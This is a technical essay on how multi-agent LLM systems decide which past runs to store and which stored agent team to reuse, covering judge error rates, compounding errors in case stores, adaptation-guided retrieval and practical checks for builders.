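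Disk storage is cheap, so a system can keep the full log of a run and show its models only a short pattern drawn from it. If the pattern turns out to omit something, a model can use the log to write a better one. The record should also include how the run was judged, the date, the backbone model and the tool versions. MASFly's three-part case has none of these.

An evaluator can check whether the short patterns still include their conditions by showing a sample to an engineer, without the logs, and asking which jobs each team should not be given. For the portal team, the answer should include upgrades that change how a program calculates money. If the pattern contains only four role descriptions and a handoff graph, neither the engineer nor the model that assembles the billing team can infer that.

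## Deciding which runs to keep

The billing team has finished its migration and its tests pass. Before the system writes a record of the team, it has to decide whether the run belongs in the repository. This decision, called admission, usually depends on a judge, and the system keeps only the runs that the judge labels successes. Keeping only these runs gives a biased picture of the system's work, even though it seems sensible not to copy teams that failed. The bias is worst on the tasks where the system most needs help.

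### Why a store of successes is biased

Suppose the company sends its system 100 documentation requests and 100 library migrations each month. The system succeeds on 90 percent of the documentation and 10 percent of the migrations. With a perfect judge, the repository gains 90 documentation teams and 10 migration teams, a ratio of 9 to 1, even though both kinds of task arrive equally often. In general, if task family $i$ makes up a share $t_i$ of the requests and the system succeeds on a share $s_i$ of them, the family's share of the store is

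$$\frac{t_i s_i}{\sum_j t_j s_j}$$

The ten migration teams probably aren't typical either. They likely come from the simplest migrations, such as the customer portal, where version 5 only renamed some functions. The repository contains none of the 90 failures, which would show what usually goes wrong.

Judges also make mistakes. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of the runs that succeeded and 30 percent of those that failed. The table shows what it would admit from 100 runs at three true success rates.

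| True success rate | Correct runs admitted | Wrong runs admitted | Share of admitted runs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 3 | 4% |
| 40% | 36 | 18 | 33% |
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 75% |

The judge has the same two pass rates in every row. The store gets worse because a weaker system produces more failures, and the judge lets the same share of them through. When the judge passes a run, the odds that the run is correct triple ($0.9/0.3 = 3$), whatever they were before. For nine in ten admitted migrations to be correct, a judge that passes 90 percent of successes could pass only about 1 percent of failures.

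These mistakes also hide the shortage of migration teams. With the fallible judge, the repository gains 84 documentation teams and 36 migration teams a month, so it looks better stocked with migration teams than it did with a perfect judge, even though 27 of those 36 teams failed.

A run can be correctly labeled a success even if a single agent might have succeeded without the team. Huang and colleagues ran a single agent on the same benchmarks as MANTA, their system that designs a team for each task. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the single agent solved 85.6 percent and MANTA solved 91.1 percent. Since the single agent failed on only 14.4 percent, at least 84 percent of MANTA's successes must have been on problems that one agent could also solve. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, the scores were 34.4 and 76.7 percent, so more than half of MANTA's successes were on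 questions that the single agent got wrong. These shares are rough because each benchmark had only 30 questions. In a store of successes, though, a run gets the same label whether or not the team was needed. MANTA used about 3.6 times as many tokens per run as the single agent, so reusing a team that wasn't needed would waste many tokens.

A correct case can also be a poor precedent because its circumstances were unusual. *Case Provenance* (Leake and Whitehead, 2007) describes a house that sold for a very high price because the buyers wanted to live near their babysitter. The recorded price is accurate, but a program that uses it to value other houses will keep overvaluing them.

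The same difficulty arises inside a run, which may contain hundreds of actions but only one label. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when an agent fails at step 15, the bad decision may have come at step 3. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of having a model guess which actions mattered. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with a memory of past lessons failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A model judge compared the failed and successful runs and traced 52 percent of the failures to a stored lesson. In 70 of the 355 cases the lesson was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task. Chance probably explains some of the remaining failures, since the agent also failed 9.7 percent of the tasks it usually solved when Lee and colleagues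 reran it without memory.

### Four admission rules on three agents

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents under four rules for deciding which runs to keep. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, another plans the next few seconds of a self-driving car's path, and the third identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent used GPT-4o-mini, started with 100 or 180 stored cases, and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. For each task, it retrieved one to four past cases as examples.

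Under the first rule, the store never changed. The second rule kept every run, the third kept the runs that a model approved, and the fourth kept only the runs whose output matched the known correct answer. Xiong and colleagues call the fourth rule human evaluation, but they used the comparison with the correct answer to simulate the human. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

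| Admission rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Keep everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Model as judge | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Strict check against ground truth | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Keeping everything was the worst rule for all three agents, and the strict check was the best. The model judge had mixed results. It nearly doubled accuracy on health records, but on network attacks the agent succeeded on only five more of 1,200 tasks than it did with a store that never changed. On driving, the agent did worse with the judge than it would have by learning nothing.

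This may be because the driving judge was told to accept any path that generally headed towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions. On the benchmark, a path succeeded only if its average distance from the recorded correct path was below a fixed limit. A path could easily meet the judge's criteria and fail the benchmark, just as a billing migration can pass its tests and produce wrong invoices. The driving agent's initial store also held recorded correct paths, so most of the paths the judge added were probably less accurate than those already there.

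In the health-records experiment, the "judge" was the agent's own signal that it considered the task complete, and 1,781 runs passed. The agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 1,000 of those runs were wrong. A store filled mostly with failures therefore beat a small store of correct cases by more than 14 points. This result counts against the simplest version of the CBR prediction, in which every wrong case makes the store worse. Perhaps a run that ends with a wrong answer often still contains code that looks in the right tables, while a run that never finishes contains little of use. The strict check added another 7.5 points with about half as many cases.

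A company rarely has a known correct answer for a live task, so the strict row is best read as an estimate of how much a very good judge would help. The four-rule comparison also used single agents that stored their own outputs. A wrong team pattern might do less damage than a wrong piece of code, because a capable model can still do good work in a badly chosen team. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on a repository of teams, and it would be well worth doing.

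### How errors compound

Bad cases matter because agents copy them. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They saw this in all three agents, and it also held when the driving agent used the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. If the stored output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error. If the judge then admits the new run, the store contains two wrong cases instead of one.

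To measure the effect, they gave the driving agent an error-free version of its memory, which retrieved the same cases for each task but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the recorded correct ones. Any difference in performance came from errors in the stored paths, not from poor retrieval. Under every rule, the agent at first did worse with its own paths than with the correct ones. The gap widened over time when the system kept everything or used the model judge. It narrowed with the strict check, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths. In a separate test, random noise in the initial paths made performance drop rapidly within 500 tasks, even though the system stored nothing new.

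A small calculation shows how errors can compound when a judge is filtering them. Take the judge from the first table and tasks on which the system succeeds 40 percent of the time when it follows a correct case. Suppose it succeeds only 5 percent of the time when it follows a wrong one. If a share $e$ of the stored cases is wrong, the failure rate on new runs is

$$f = 0.6 + 0.35e$$

and the share of wrong runs among those the judge admits is

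$$e' = \frac{0.3f}{0.9(1-f) + 0.3f}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a store starts with only correct cases, each round retrieves only cases from the round before, and the judge passes 30 percent of failures. The share of wrong cases is 33 percent after one round, 46 after two, 51 after three and 54 after four, and it settles at about 57. Meanwhile, the success rate falls from 40 percent to about 20. If the judge passed only 1 percent of failures, the share of wrong cases would stay below 2 percent. Real systems also retrieve older cases, which slows the decline. But a builder who measures the judge's errors only in the first month will underestimate how large the share of wrong cases can become.

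Much CBR research assumed that a system would soon learn whether each solution had worked. Leake and Whitehead called this assumption the "fallacy of feedback". Feedback may come months later or not at all. One help desk they cite received responses from under 8 percent of its users.

Their example is a program that decides on loans of $20,000 by copying the decision for the applicant with the nearest income. It starts with two stored cases, a refusal at an income of $40,000 and an approval at $125,000. If applicants with incomes of $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 apply in that order, the program refuses all three, because each refusal becomes the nearest precedent for the next applicant. If they apply in the reverse order, it approves the applicants with incomes of $100,000 and $80,000. Without feedback, the program cannot detect that its decisions depend on the order of the applications.

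Leake and Whitehead also ran a program that predicted house prices by adapting the price of the most similar house, and stored each prediction as a new case. The average error of the stored prices increased with the average number of adaptations between a case and a known correct price. For the same reason, a team pattern is suspect if a model has rewritten it five times since anyone last checked a result.

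### Rules that survive deletion

Errors can also persist in another way when a repository stores general rules or procedures. Suppose it contains the rule "a library upgrade is complete when the tests pass". The billing team follows the rule and doesn't check any invoices. An engineer later deletes the rule, but the log of the billing run remains, labelled a success. The next time a model draws lessons from the logs, it finds that the team stopped when the tests passed, and it writes the rule again.

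In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for cases where a faulty rule shapes a run and a new rule drawn from that run repeats the fault, even if the first rule no longer exists. This could happen in systems that store team patterns. MASFly, for example, uses older procedures to shape teams, then turns the successful teams into new procedures. It learns only from tasks with known outcomes, which should limit the damage, but a version that learned from live tasks wouldn't have that protection.

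The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores past runs and their outcomes but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the system retrieves past runs and either gives them directly to the agent or has a model turn them into guidance. The guidance can describe useful patterns of action from successful runs, set out a broader plan, or warn against mistakes from failed runs. A selection rule chooses among these options based on how well each did on similar tasks. The system discards the guidance after the run.

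Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated text versions of household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The agents ran on Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next or Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, and then they froze the memory and measured success on held-out tasks. The table shows final success rates in percent for four of the nine pairings of model and benchmark, and the average over all nine. ReAct is an agent that keeps no memory between tasks, and Reflexion is an earlier method that stores an agent's written reflections.

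| What the system keeps | Llama, ScienceWorld | Qwen, ALFWorld | Gemma, ALFWorld | Gemma, ScienceWorld | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 9.4 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
| Reflections (Reflexion) | 22.8 | 87.3 | 98.0 | 44.5 | 52.9 |
| Runs only | 20.0 | 84.4 | 96.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Lessons only | 18.9 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Runs and lessons | 7.2 | 81.9 | 95.3 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
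| Runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 30.6 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 54.1 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations. With Gemma, it lost to Reflexion on household tasks by less than a point and to the store of runs and lessons on science tasks by about two. Its score in the second case varied by more than six points between repeated runs, so neither loss is clear. More surprisingly, adding lessons to a store of runs lowered the average score by about four points. With Llama on the science tasks, the agent did worse with both runs and lessons than with no memory.

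The comparison in the table changes several things at once, since Anti-Persistence also chooses how to use its runs. Wang and colleagues therefore compared two versions that used guidance in the same way during the current task but differed in whether they stored it afterwards. With Llama, discarding the guidance raised success from 26.7 to 54.7 percent on household tasks and from 34.0 to 46.3 percent on shopping. With Qwen, the gains were smaller, from 92.7 to 96.0 percent and from 47.3 to 54.0 percent. These results are good reasons to be wary of stored lessons, especially with a weaker backbone model, but they don't show that error reproduction caused the harm. A stored lesson can also mislead an agent directly or take the place of a useful run.

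The evidence that faulty rules produce more faulty rules is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were themselves flagged more often than other rules, and the largest gap was 55 points. But a rule about difficult tasks will look harmful because the tasks are difficult, and so will any new rule drawn from those tasks. The analysis also omits the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gaps are. A better test would plant a faulty rule, delete it after one round, and compare how often it reappeared with how often it arose in a store that never contained it.

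A repository of team patterns can't easily discard every lesson, because a team pattern is itself a kind of lesson. A builder could keep the full logs and have a model write a new pattern for each task. A less drastic option is WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues that keeps each lesson but links it to the run it came from. The agent can open that run if a lesson is vague, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failure. Averaged over eight test sets, the agent scored 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. Wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 26 failures on previously solved tasks without the links and 13 with them.

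Filtering the lessons can also help, but not in every case. When GPT-5.5 checked each new lesson before it was stored, success on the shopping tasks with a store of lessons rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when Wang and colleagues added the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Although they report no measure of uncertainty for these figures, the second result suggests that a lesson can pass a strong model's inspection and still make an agent worse.

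Leake and Whitehead's answer was to record each case's provenance, meaning the earlier cases it came from. When someone corrects a case, the system can then correct the cases derived from it. In their experiments, the best versions of this method reduced the error in the store by 12 to 17 percent compared with correcting only the one case. Using provenance to check the cases with the longest chains of adaptation first reduced error by 75 percent on one data set and 82 percent on the other, compared with checking cases at random.

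For agent teams, the record has to list the patterns in the orchestrator's prompt during each run. Without that list, an engineer who deletes the rule about passing tests can't find the billing run that followed it. The engineer should also correct that run's label, since a model may otherwise learn the same rule from it.

### What failed runs are good for

CBR researchers were storing failures on purpose by the mid-1980s. Hammond's *CHEF* (1986) describes a program that planned Szechwan recipes by changing old ones. The program stored successful plans under the goals they met and the problems they avoided. It stored failures under the features of a situation that predicted them, so that it could anticipate problems before planning. Hammond's *Learning to Anticipate and Avoid Planning Problems Through the Explanation of Failures* explains that the program found those features by working out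 what had caused each failure.

The choice of index matters for teams because it affects which past failures the system retrieves. If the repository stores the failed billing migration under "library upgrade", the system will probably retrieve it along with dozens of successful upgrades. Storing it under "the program calculates money" will make the warning appear for a payroll or tax job, even one whose description looks nothing like the billing request. But a person or model first has to work out that rounding caused the failure. With only the label "failed", the system may avoid a good team that had bad luck.

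Repairs can also remain after they are no longer needed. Leake and Whitehead describe how CHEF might fix a recipe by cooking two ingredients separately. If it later replaced those ingredients with others that could go in the same pan, it would still cook the new ones separately. A team pattern can accumulate unnecessary checkers in the same way, and a judge that looks only for success will never flag them.

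Failures can also improve retrieval. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations Through Explanation-Based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* (Ihrig and Kambhampati, 1997) describes a planner that identified why a retrieved case had led to a failure. It then changed which problems it treated as similar and stored a new case to cover the gap.

Recent systems differ widely in what they store. DS-Agent, a data-science system that *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* compares with its own design, stores a program only if the program improved performance. ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from both successes and failures. The table compares both with systems from earlier sections.

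| System | What enters the store | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| DS-Agent | Programs that improved performance | A measured score |
| Memento | Every run, with its outcome | Usually a reference answer |
| MASFly | Procedures from successes; lessons from failures in a separate pool | Known outcomes of training tasks |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons from successes and failures | A model without a reference answer |
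| Anti-Persistence | Every run, with its outcome, but no lessons | The simulated environment |
| MANTA | General lessons from batches of runs | A model that looks for signs of trouble |

ReasoningBank is the main evidence that a system can learn from failures without a reliable judge. On online shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it solved 46.5 percent when it learned only from successes and 49.7 percent when it also learned from failures, a difference of about six tasks. Its judge was right about 73 percent of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues report that the system tolerates such errors fairly well. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank stores general advice, such as "check every page of the results", which can be sound even if the judge mislabelled the run it came from. A complete team pattern is less protected from these errors, because it is useful mainly as a record that this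 particular team worked.

A failed run may also have succeeded at something other than its goal. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs with a goal that the agent did achieve, and uses them as training data. Models trained this way did 7.6 to 11.4 percent better than models trained on successes alone. The idea should carry over to a repository of past runs, although Ding used it to train models. For example, the failed billing team might have produced an accurate list of everything that changed in version 5. The system could then store the team's first two steps as a good way to analyse an upgrade, as long as the record doesn't present them as a way to complete one.

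### When the judge sees only part of a run

A judge can look at the result of a run, how the agents worked, or both. MANTA's auditor looks only at how they worked, so the system can learn from live tasks that have no known answer. The auditor checks the log for problems such as an idle branch, an action that two agents both performed, or an answer that nobody checked.

Huang and colleagues tested the auditor on 450 runs. The runs it flagged for repair were correct 62.5 percent of the time and the rest 83.2 percent, so the log does contain information about whether the answer is right. But the auditor flagged only 75 of the 117 runs with wrong answers, and it also flagged 125 of the 333 with right ones. If it were used to decide which runs to admit, it would therefore admit about 62 percent of successes and 36 percent of failures, which is weaker than the invented judge in the first table.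 If those rates held on tasks with a 10 percent success rate, about 84 percent of the admitted runs would be wrong.

That estimate somewhat underrates the auditor. Huang and colleagues scored the final answers, and some flagged runs were correct because MANTA had repaired them. The playbook's "clean" label is also stricter, partly because it requires a firm consensus. But rewarding consensus is risky. Agents that share a backbone are likely to share its blind spots, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such agents can agree on a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. Over many rounds, a playbook built on this label could favour teams that agree easily over teams that find mistakes. In the migration example, a team that argued about invoices would get a worse label than a team that never considered them.

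Looking only at the result has the opposite weakness. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a model to find them. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 percent of runs with four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged clean runs just as often, because the text it saw was the same. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk follows fixed rules, which makes its steps much easier to check than a migration's. Even so, a judge of agent teams should see the log as well as the result.

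### Checks for a builder

The following checks need some human time and a few extra runs, but none requires a new model.

1. Have an engineer inspect a sample of admitted runs from each task family, looking at the work itself and not the agents' summary. If 10 out of 50 are wrong, the true share is probably between 11 and 33 percent. A smaller sample of rejected runs will show whether the judge is throwing away good teams.
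2. Plant faults in correct runs and compare how often the judge flags the altered and original versions. For migrations, the engineer could change how the program rounds currency in a way that the existing tests don't detect.
3. Log every attempt, including those that stay out of the repository. Compare the mix of tasks in the store with the mix of requests, and treat a family with many requests and few cases as a known gap.
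4. Rerun some admitted tasks with a single agent. If it succeeds repeatedly, record that with the case or store the single agent instead of the team.
5. Record which stored cases each team received. When a case turns out to be wrong, check the runs that used it and any patterns that a model later drew from those runs.
6. Send a small share of requests to a copy of the system whose store never changes. If the growing store doesn't do better than the frozen one, stop admitting runs until the judge improves.
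7. Spend human review where the system usually fails. With the judge from the first table, reviewing a month's 84 admitted documentation teams would remove 3 failures, while reviewing the 36 migration teams would remove 27.

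## Choosing which past team to reuse

Suppose the migrated billing service rounds invoices wrongly, and the company asks its system to fix the bug. The system has to pick one of the dozens of teams now admitted to the repository, or decide that none is suitable. Most systems pick the team whose old task reads most like the new request. CBR researchers showed in the 1990s that this method can pick the wrong case most of the time, and language-model agents have a similar problem.

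### How similarity search works

A text encoder, which is a small language model, turns each task description into an embedding. WorkflowOps, for example, uses lists of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, so the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom removes the effect of each list's size. Two lists that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two with nothing in common have a cosine of 0. The system computes the cosine for every stored task and returns the $k$ nearest cases, or every case above a threshold.

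The table shows a toy version with three numbers per task, which measure how much the text is about invoices, about version 5 and about changing code. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such readable meaning.)

| Task | Invoices | Version 5 | Changing code | Cosine with the new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: fix the invoice rounding bug that came with version 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Stored: find out why invoices round wrongly since version 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
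| Stored: correct the date format on shipping labels | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

The search returns the diagnosis team, in which one agent read the logs, another read the code, and a planner wrote an explanation and stopped. Its findings would help whoever fixes the bug, but a new team organised the same way would explain the bug again without fixing it. The new job needs an editor to change the code and a tester to send failures back. The shipping-label team had both, but it ranks far lower because its subject is different.

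Multiplying the third column by four would reverse the order, with a cosine of 0.81 for the label team and 0.67 for the diagnosis team. But someone has to know in advance that this column matters most, and it may not matter most for a different request.

Plain similarity search can still help. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) let agents retrieve runs that other agents had added to a shared store. They report better results in fewer steps on household tasks and websites. It remains unclear how much a better choice of case would add.

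Surface features also strongly influenced what people remembered in psychological experiments that López de Mántaras and colleagues describe, although the same people could easily compare two cases once they had both in front of them. This suggests a two-stage search, in which a fast similarity search finds candidates and a slower comparison looks at their structure. An agent system could fetch the twenty nearest tasks and have a model compare how each team divided the work. The first stage has to return many candidates, though, because if the repository holds thirty tasks about invoices, the shipping-label team won't be among the nearest twenty.

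### Preferring the case that is easiest to adapt

Smyth and Keane (1994), in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, argued that a system should retrieve the case it can most easily adapt, even if another case looks more like the new problem. Their program, Déjà Vu, wrote control software for vehicles that carry steel coils around a mill. Its "specialists" each made one kind of change to an old program, such as altering a vehicle's speed, and its ten "strategies" repaired the side effects of such changes. Each specialist came with a description of its change, so Déjà Vu could check which changes were possible without making them.

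Retrieval took three steps:

1. Discard every case that no specialist could help turn into the new program.
2. Match the features of each remaining case to those of the new problem, counting a match only if a specialist can convert one into the other. Drop any case that leaves part of the problem unmatched, and estimate the work from the specialists it needs.
3. Work out which side effects the changes could cause, add the estimated effort of repairing them, and choose the case with the lowest cost.

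In one example, the new program had to move a loaded vehicle at two speeds, and the stored program moved an empty vehicle at one speed. Déjà Vu had specialists for both differences. It also predicted that the faster vehicle might run out of power, and that the height of the vehicle's platform would have to suit the diameter of the coil. Without a specialist for speed, Déjà Vu would have rejected the stored program, however similar it was in other ways.

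Smyth and Keane compared adaptation-guided retrieval with a standard similarity measure on 45 problems. When all 45 stored cases came from one plant layout, the similarity measure picked the most adaptable case 70 percent of the time. With 120 cases from eight layouts, it did so only 12 percent of the time. It favored cases from the same plant as the new problem because they mentioned the same vehicles and machines, though a case from another plant was often easier to adapt. Adaptation-guided retrieval picked the most adaptable case every time, but this is partly by design, since it ranks cases using the same knowledge that makes them easy or hard to adapt.

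The timing test is better evidence of a practical benefit. With 100 stored cases, the similarity-based version took 280 seconds to solve the 45 problems, and the adaptation-guided version took 120. The speed-up was somewhere between two and three times, because it is larger when calculated from the reported averages per problem, 6.22 and 2.07 seconds, than from those totals.

The fall from 70 to 12 percent is a concern for anyone with a varied repository. A company's task descriptions are full of names such as "billing service" and "customer portal", which could distort a search as the names of the steel mill's machines did. A builder can test this easily by replacing the names with general terms such as "a service" before computing the embeddings, and checking whether the search picks better teams.

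### Estimating the cost for a team

Déjà Vu relied on its designers to write the specialists and estimate how much work each would take. Leake, Kinley and Wilson, in *A Case Study of Case-Based CBR*, objected that such estimates stay fixed while the system learns new ways to adapt. Their disaster-response planner, DIAL, recorded each adaptation and the number of steps it took. To estimate how hard an old plan would be to adapt, DIAL found the most relevant past adaptation for each of the plan's problems. It multiplied the number of steps in each by a factor for how different the two situations were, then added up the results.

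In a test on 18 disasters, the planner DIAL started with five stored plans. Storing adaptations made it much faster. When it also stored new plans, it became slower than with stored adaptations alone, probably because the new plans looked relevant but were harder to adapt with the experience it had. Choosing plans by an estimate of how hard they would be to adapt restored its earlier speed.

The closest precedent for teams comes from research on workflows, which are ordered sets of steps like those in a team pattern. Bergmann, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Retrieving Adaptable Cases in Process-Oriented Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a cook who wants a dish with tomato and tuna that involves cooking rather than baking. A tuna pizza matches both ingredients, but the system may have no way to turn baking into cooking. A spaghetti recipe is a better start, since changing its ingredients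 is easy. They score a case $C$ for a query $q$ as

$$utility(q,C) = sim(q,C) + (1 - sim(q,C)) \cdot A(q,C)$$

where $A$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining mismatch that adaptation should remove. To estimate it, the system tries in advance to adapt every stored workflow towards every other one and measures how much closer each gets. For the 58 pasta recipes in their evaluation, that means 3,306 trial adaptations.

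This formula doesn't work well with cosine similarity. The diagnosis team would score at least 0.96 even if the system couldn't adapt it at all, and the shipping-label team would need an $A$ of more than 0.9 to beat it. The formula makes sense only if the similarity score reflects how much of the request a case already satisfies, as it does in Bergmann and colleagues' measure. For teams, a builder could use the share of required roles, tools and handoffs that the old team already has.

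Language-model agents also change what makes a past team hard to adapt. A model can rewrite four role descriptions in one call, however much has to change. The greater risk is that it will miss a necessary change, such as adding an invoice check to a billing upgrade. A system could estimate this risk before a run by asking a model to list what each candidate team lacks for the new task. For the rounding bug, the diagnosis team needs an editor, a tester, a loop between them and a different stopping rule. The label team needs only access to the billing code and a test for invoices. Each list takes a few thousand tokens, compared with perhaps hundreds of thousands for a full run.

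Such a list can reveal a missing role, but not whether the rewritten team will work well. A builder should save the lists and check, after about a hundred runs, whether teams with longer lists fail more often. If they don't, the estimate is useless for ranking teams.

Evangelos Simoudis and James Miller proposed a stricter check in 1990, which López de Mántaras and colleagues call validated retrieval. Each case stores a few tests and their results. The system runs the same tests on the new problem and accepts the case only if every result matches. For the team that upgraded the customer portal, one test might be "Does version 5 change any calculation that this service performs?" The stored answer is no, but the answer for the billing service is yes, so the system would have rejected the team before the faulty migration began. The method works only if the person or model that stored the case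 included the right test.

### Similar records that don't help

Agents don't always imitate a record whose task resembles the new one. Xiong and colleagues found that for some records, the agent's output was very different from the stored output even though the tasks looked similar. They call this misaligned experience replay. In their view, such a record gives the agent little guidance, so the agent has to rely on its own reasoning.

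Tracking each record's performance revealed the pattern. Once agents had used a record more than a set number of times, the system averaged the scores of those runs and deleted the record if the average was too low. The deleted records were about as similar to the new tasks as the surviving ones, but the agents' outputs resembled the deleted records much less. The similarity score therefore couldn't have identified them in advance. The table shows how the deletions affected the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

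| Judge and policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check, no deletion | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict check, poor records deleted | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Model as judge, no deletion | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Model as judge, poor records deleted | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |

Deleting records helped all three agents when a strict check compared results with known answers, although the driving agent gained only about 17 tasks in 2,000. When a model judged the results instead, deletion made two of the three agents worse. Past results can be used to identify useful records only if the judge scores those results accurately.

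These results don't prove that misalignment caused the failures. An agent may produce a different output because it sensibly ignored a poor example, in which case the record does harm mainly by taking the place of a better one. A record may also have a low average because the system keeps retrieving it for hard tasks. So a builder who tracks each stored team's success rate should compare it with the rates of other teams on the same kind of task, since a migration team that succeeds half the time may be the best one available.

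### Three alternatives to plain similarity

The table compares MASFly, which ranks old tasks by wording and needs, with three recent systems that replace or supplement similarity.

| System | What it compares | What it does if nothing fits well | Do past results affect the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASFly | The wording and needs of old and new tasks | Returns the two nearest cases anyway | No |
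| EvoTeam | The division of work the task needs and the one each team supports | Builds a new team | Only through revised team descriptions |
| WorkflowOps | The skill each subtask needs and each agent's description | Creates a new agent | No |
| Memento, learned version | The task and each stored case, to predict success | Returns the highest-scoring cases anyway | Yes |

**Matching the division of work.** EvoTeam would probably handle the rounding bug correctly, because its selector looks for a team that can change and test code and ignores whether the past task had a similar subject. The best evidence comes from training on a mixture of tasks, where a bad match is most likely. Cao and colleagues compared training each system on four benchmarks separately with training it on all four together. The average score of Meta-Team, which keeps one shared team, fell from 58.30 to 55.55 with the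 mixture, while EvoTeam's rose slightly, from 58.85 to 59.58.

That fits the idea that matching on the division of work keeps a system from reusing unsuitable precedents. But EvoTeam differs from Meta-Team in several other ways, such as keeping separate handoff rules for each team. A direct test would keep EvoTeam's library and replace only the selector with a cosine search over past tasks.

WorkflowOps matches subtasks to single agents, not whole teams, and can create a new agent when the best match has a cosine similarity below a threshold of 0.45. Cheng and colleagues tested the system with and without agent creation on 300 problems in code, mathematics and question answering. Without it, the pass rate fell from 87.0 to 85.3 percent when agents worked one after another, and from 89.0 to 85.0 percent when some worked in parallel. In the sequential version, agent creation solved about five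 more problems but used nearly three times as many tokens per problem (about 43,600 instead of 15,900).

The starting pool probably didn't suit the test, since 11 of the original agents were for business tasks and only four for engineering. Cheng and colleagues don't report results for thresholds other than 0.45, so a builder has no reason to copy that number. Their results do show that the similarity measure matters. When they replaced embeddings with a method based on the words two texts share, the sequential pass rate fell to 78.5 percent.

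**Learning from results.** Memento's learned retriever ranks cases by a small network's estimate, $Q(s,c)$, of the chance of success on task $s$ with case $c$. After each run, training reduces the loss

$$L = -r \log Q(s,c) - (1-r)\log(1 - Q(s,c))$$

where $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the diagnosis team kept failing on requests to fix bugs, its predicted value for such requests would fall, even though their wording was close.

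In Zhou and colleagues' test over five rounds of learning, the learned retriever beat retrieval by similarity in every round, but only by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The gain may be small partly because success depends mostly on the task and the backbone model. If a question is easy, the agent succeeds whichever cases it is given, and all of them get credit. A network can therefore predict success well by recognising easy questions, but this doesn't help it choose between cases. To learn which team is better, the system needs results from different teams on similar tasks.

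### When to return nothing

A retriever should be able to return nothing when no past team fits the request. The system can then build a team from scratch or use a single agent, without giving the model a misleading precedent. Unmatched requests also show the builder where the repository has gaps.

To set the threshold, a builder can rerun a sample of past tasks, once with the nearest stored team and once with a fresh team. Each task's own record must be out of the store during the test, or the search will simply find it. Suppose the results for 400 tasks, 100 in each row, look like this:

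| Cosine of the nearest task | Success with the stored team | Success with a fresh team |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 82% | 68% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 75% | 69% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 64% | 67% |
| Below 0.7 | 47% | 66% |

The stored team stops being the better choice at a cosine of about 0.8. With 100 tasks per row, however, a difference of up to about 12 points could be chance, so only the top and bottom rows are clear. The right threshold could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and costs can settle where in that range to put it. If a success is worth $V$, the system should reuse the stored team when

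$$V\,(p_{stored} - p_{fresh}) > C_{stored} - C_{fresh}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $C$ the cost of a run. If designing a fresh team is expensive, reuse can pay even when the stored team is slightly less likely to succeed. If a failure sends wrong invoices to customers, $V$ is large and small differences in success matter more than tokens.

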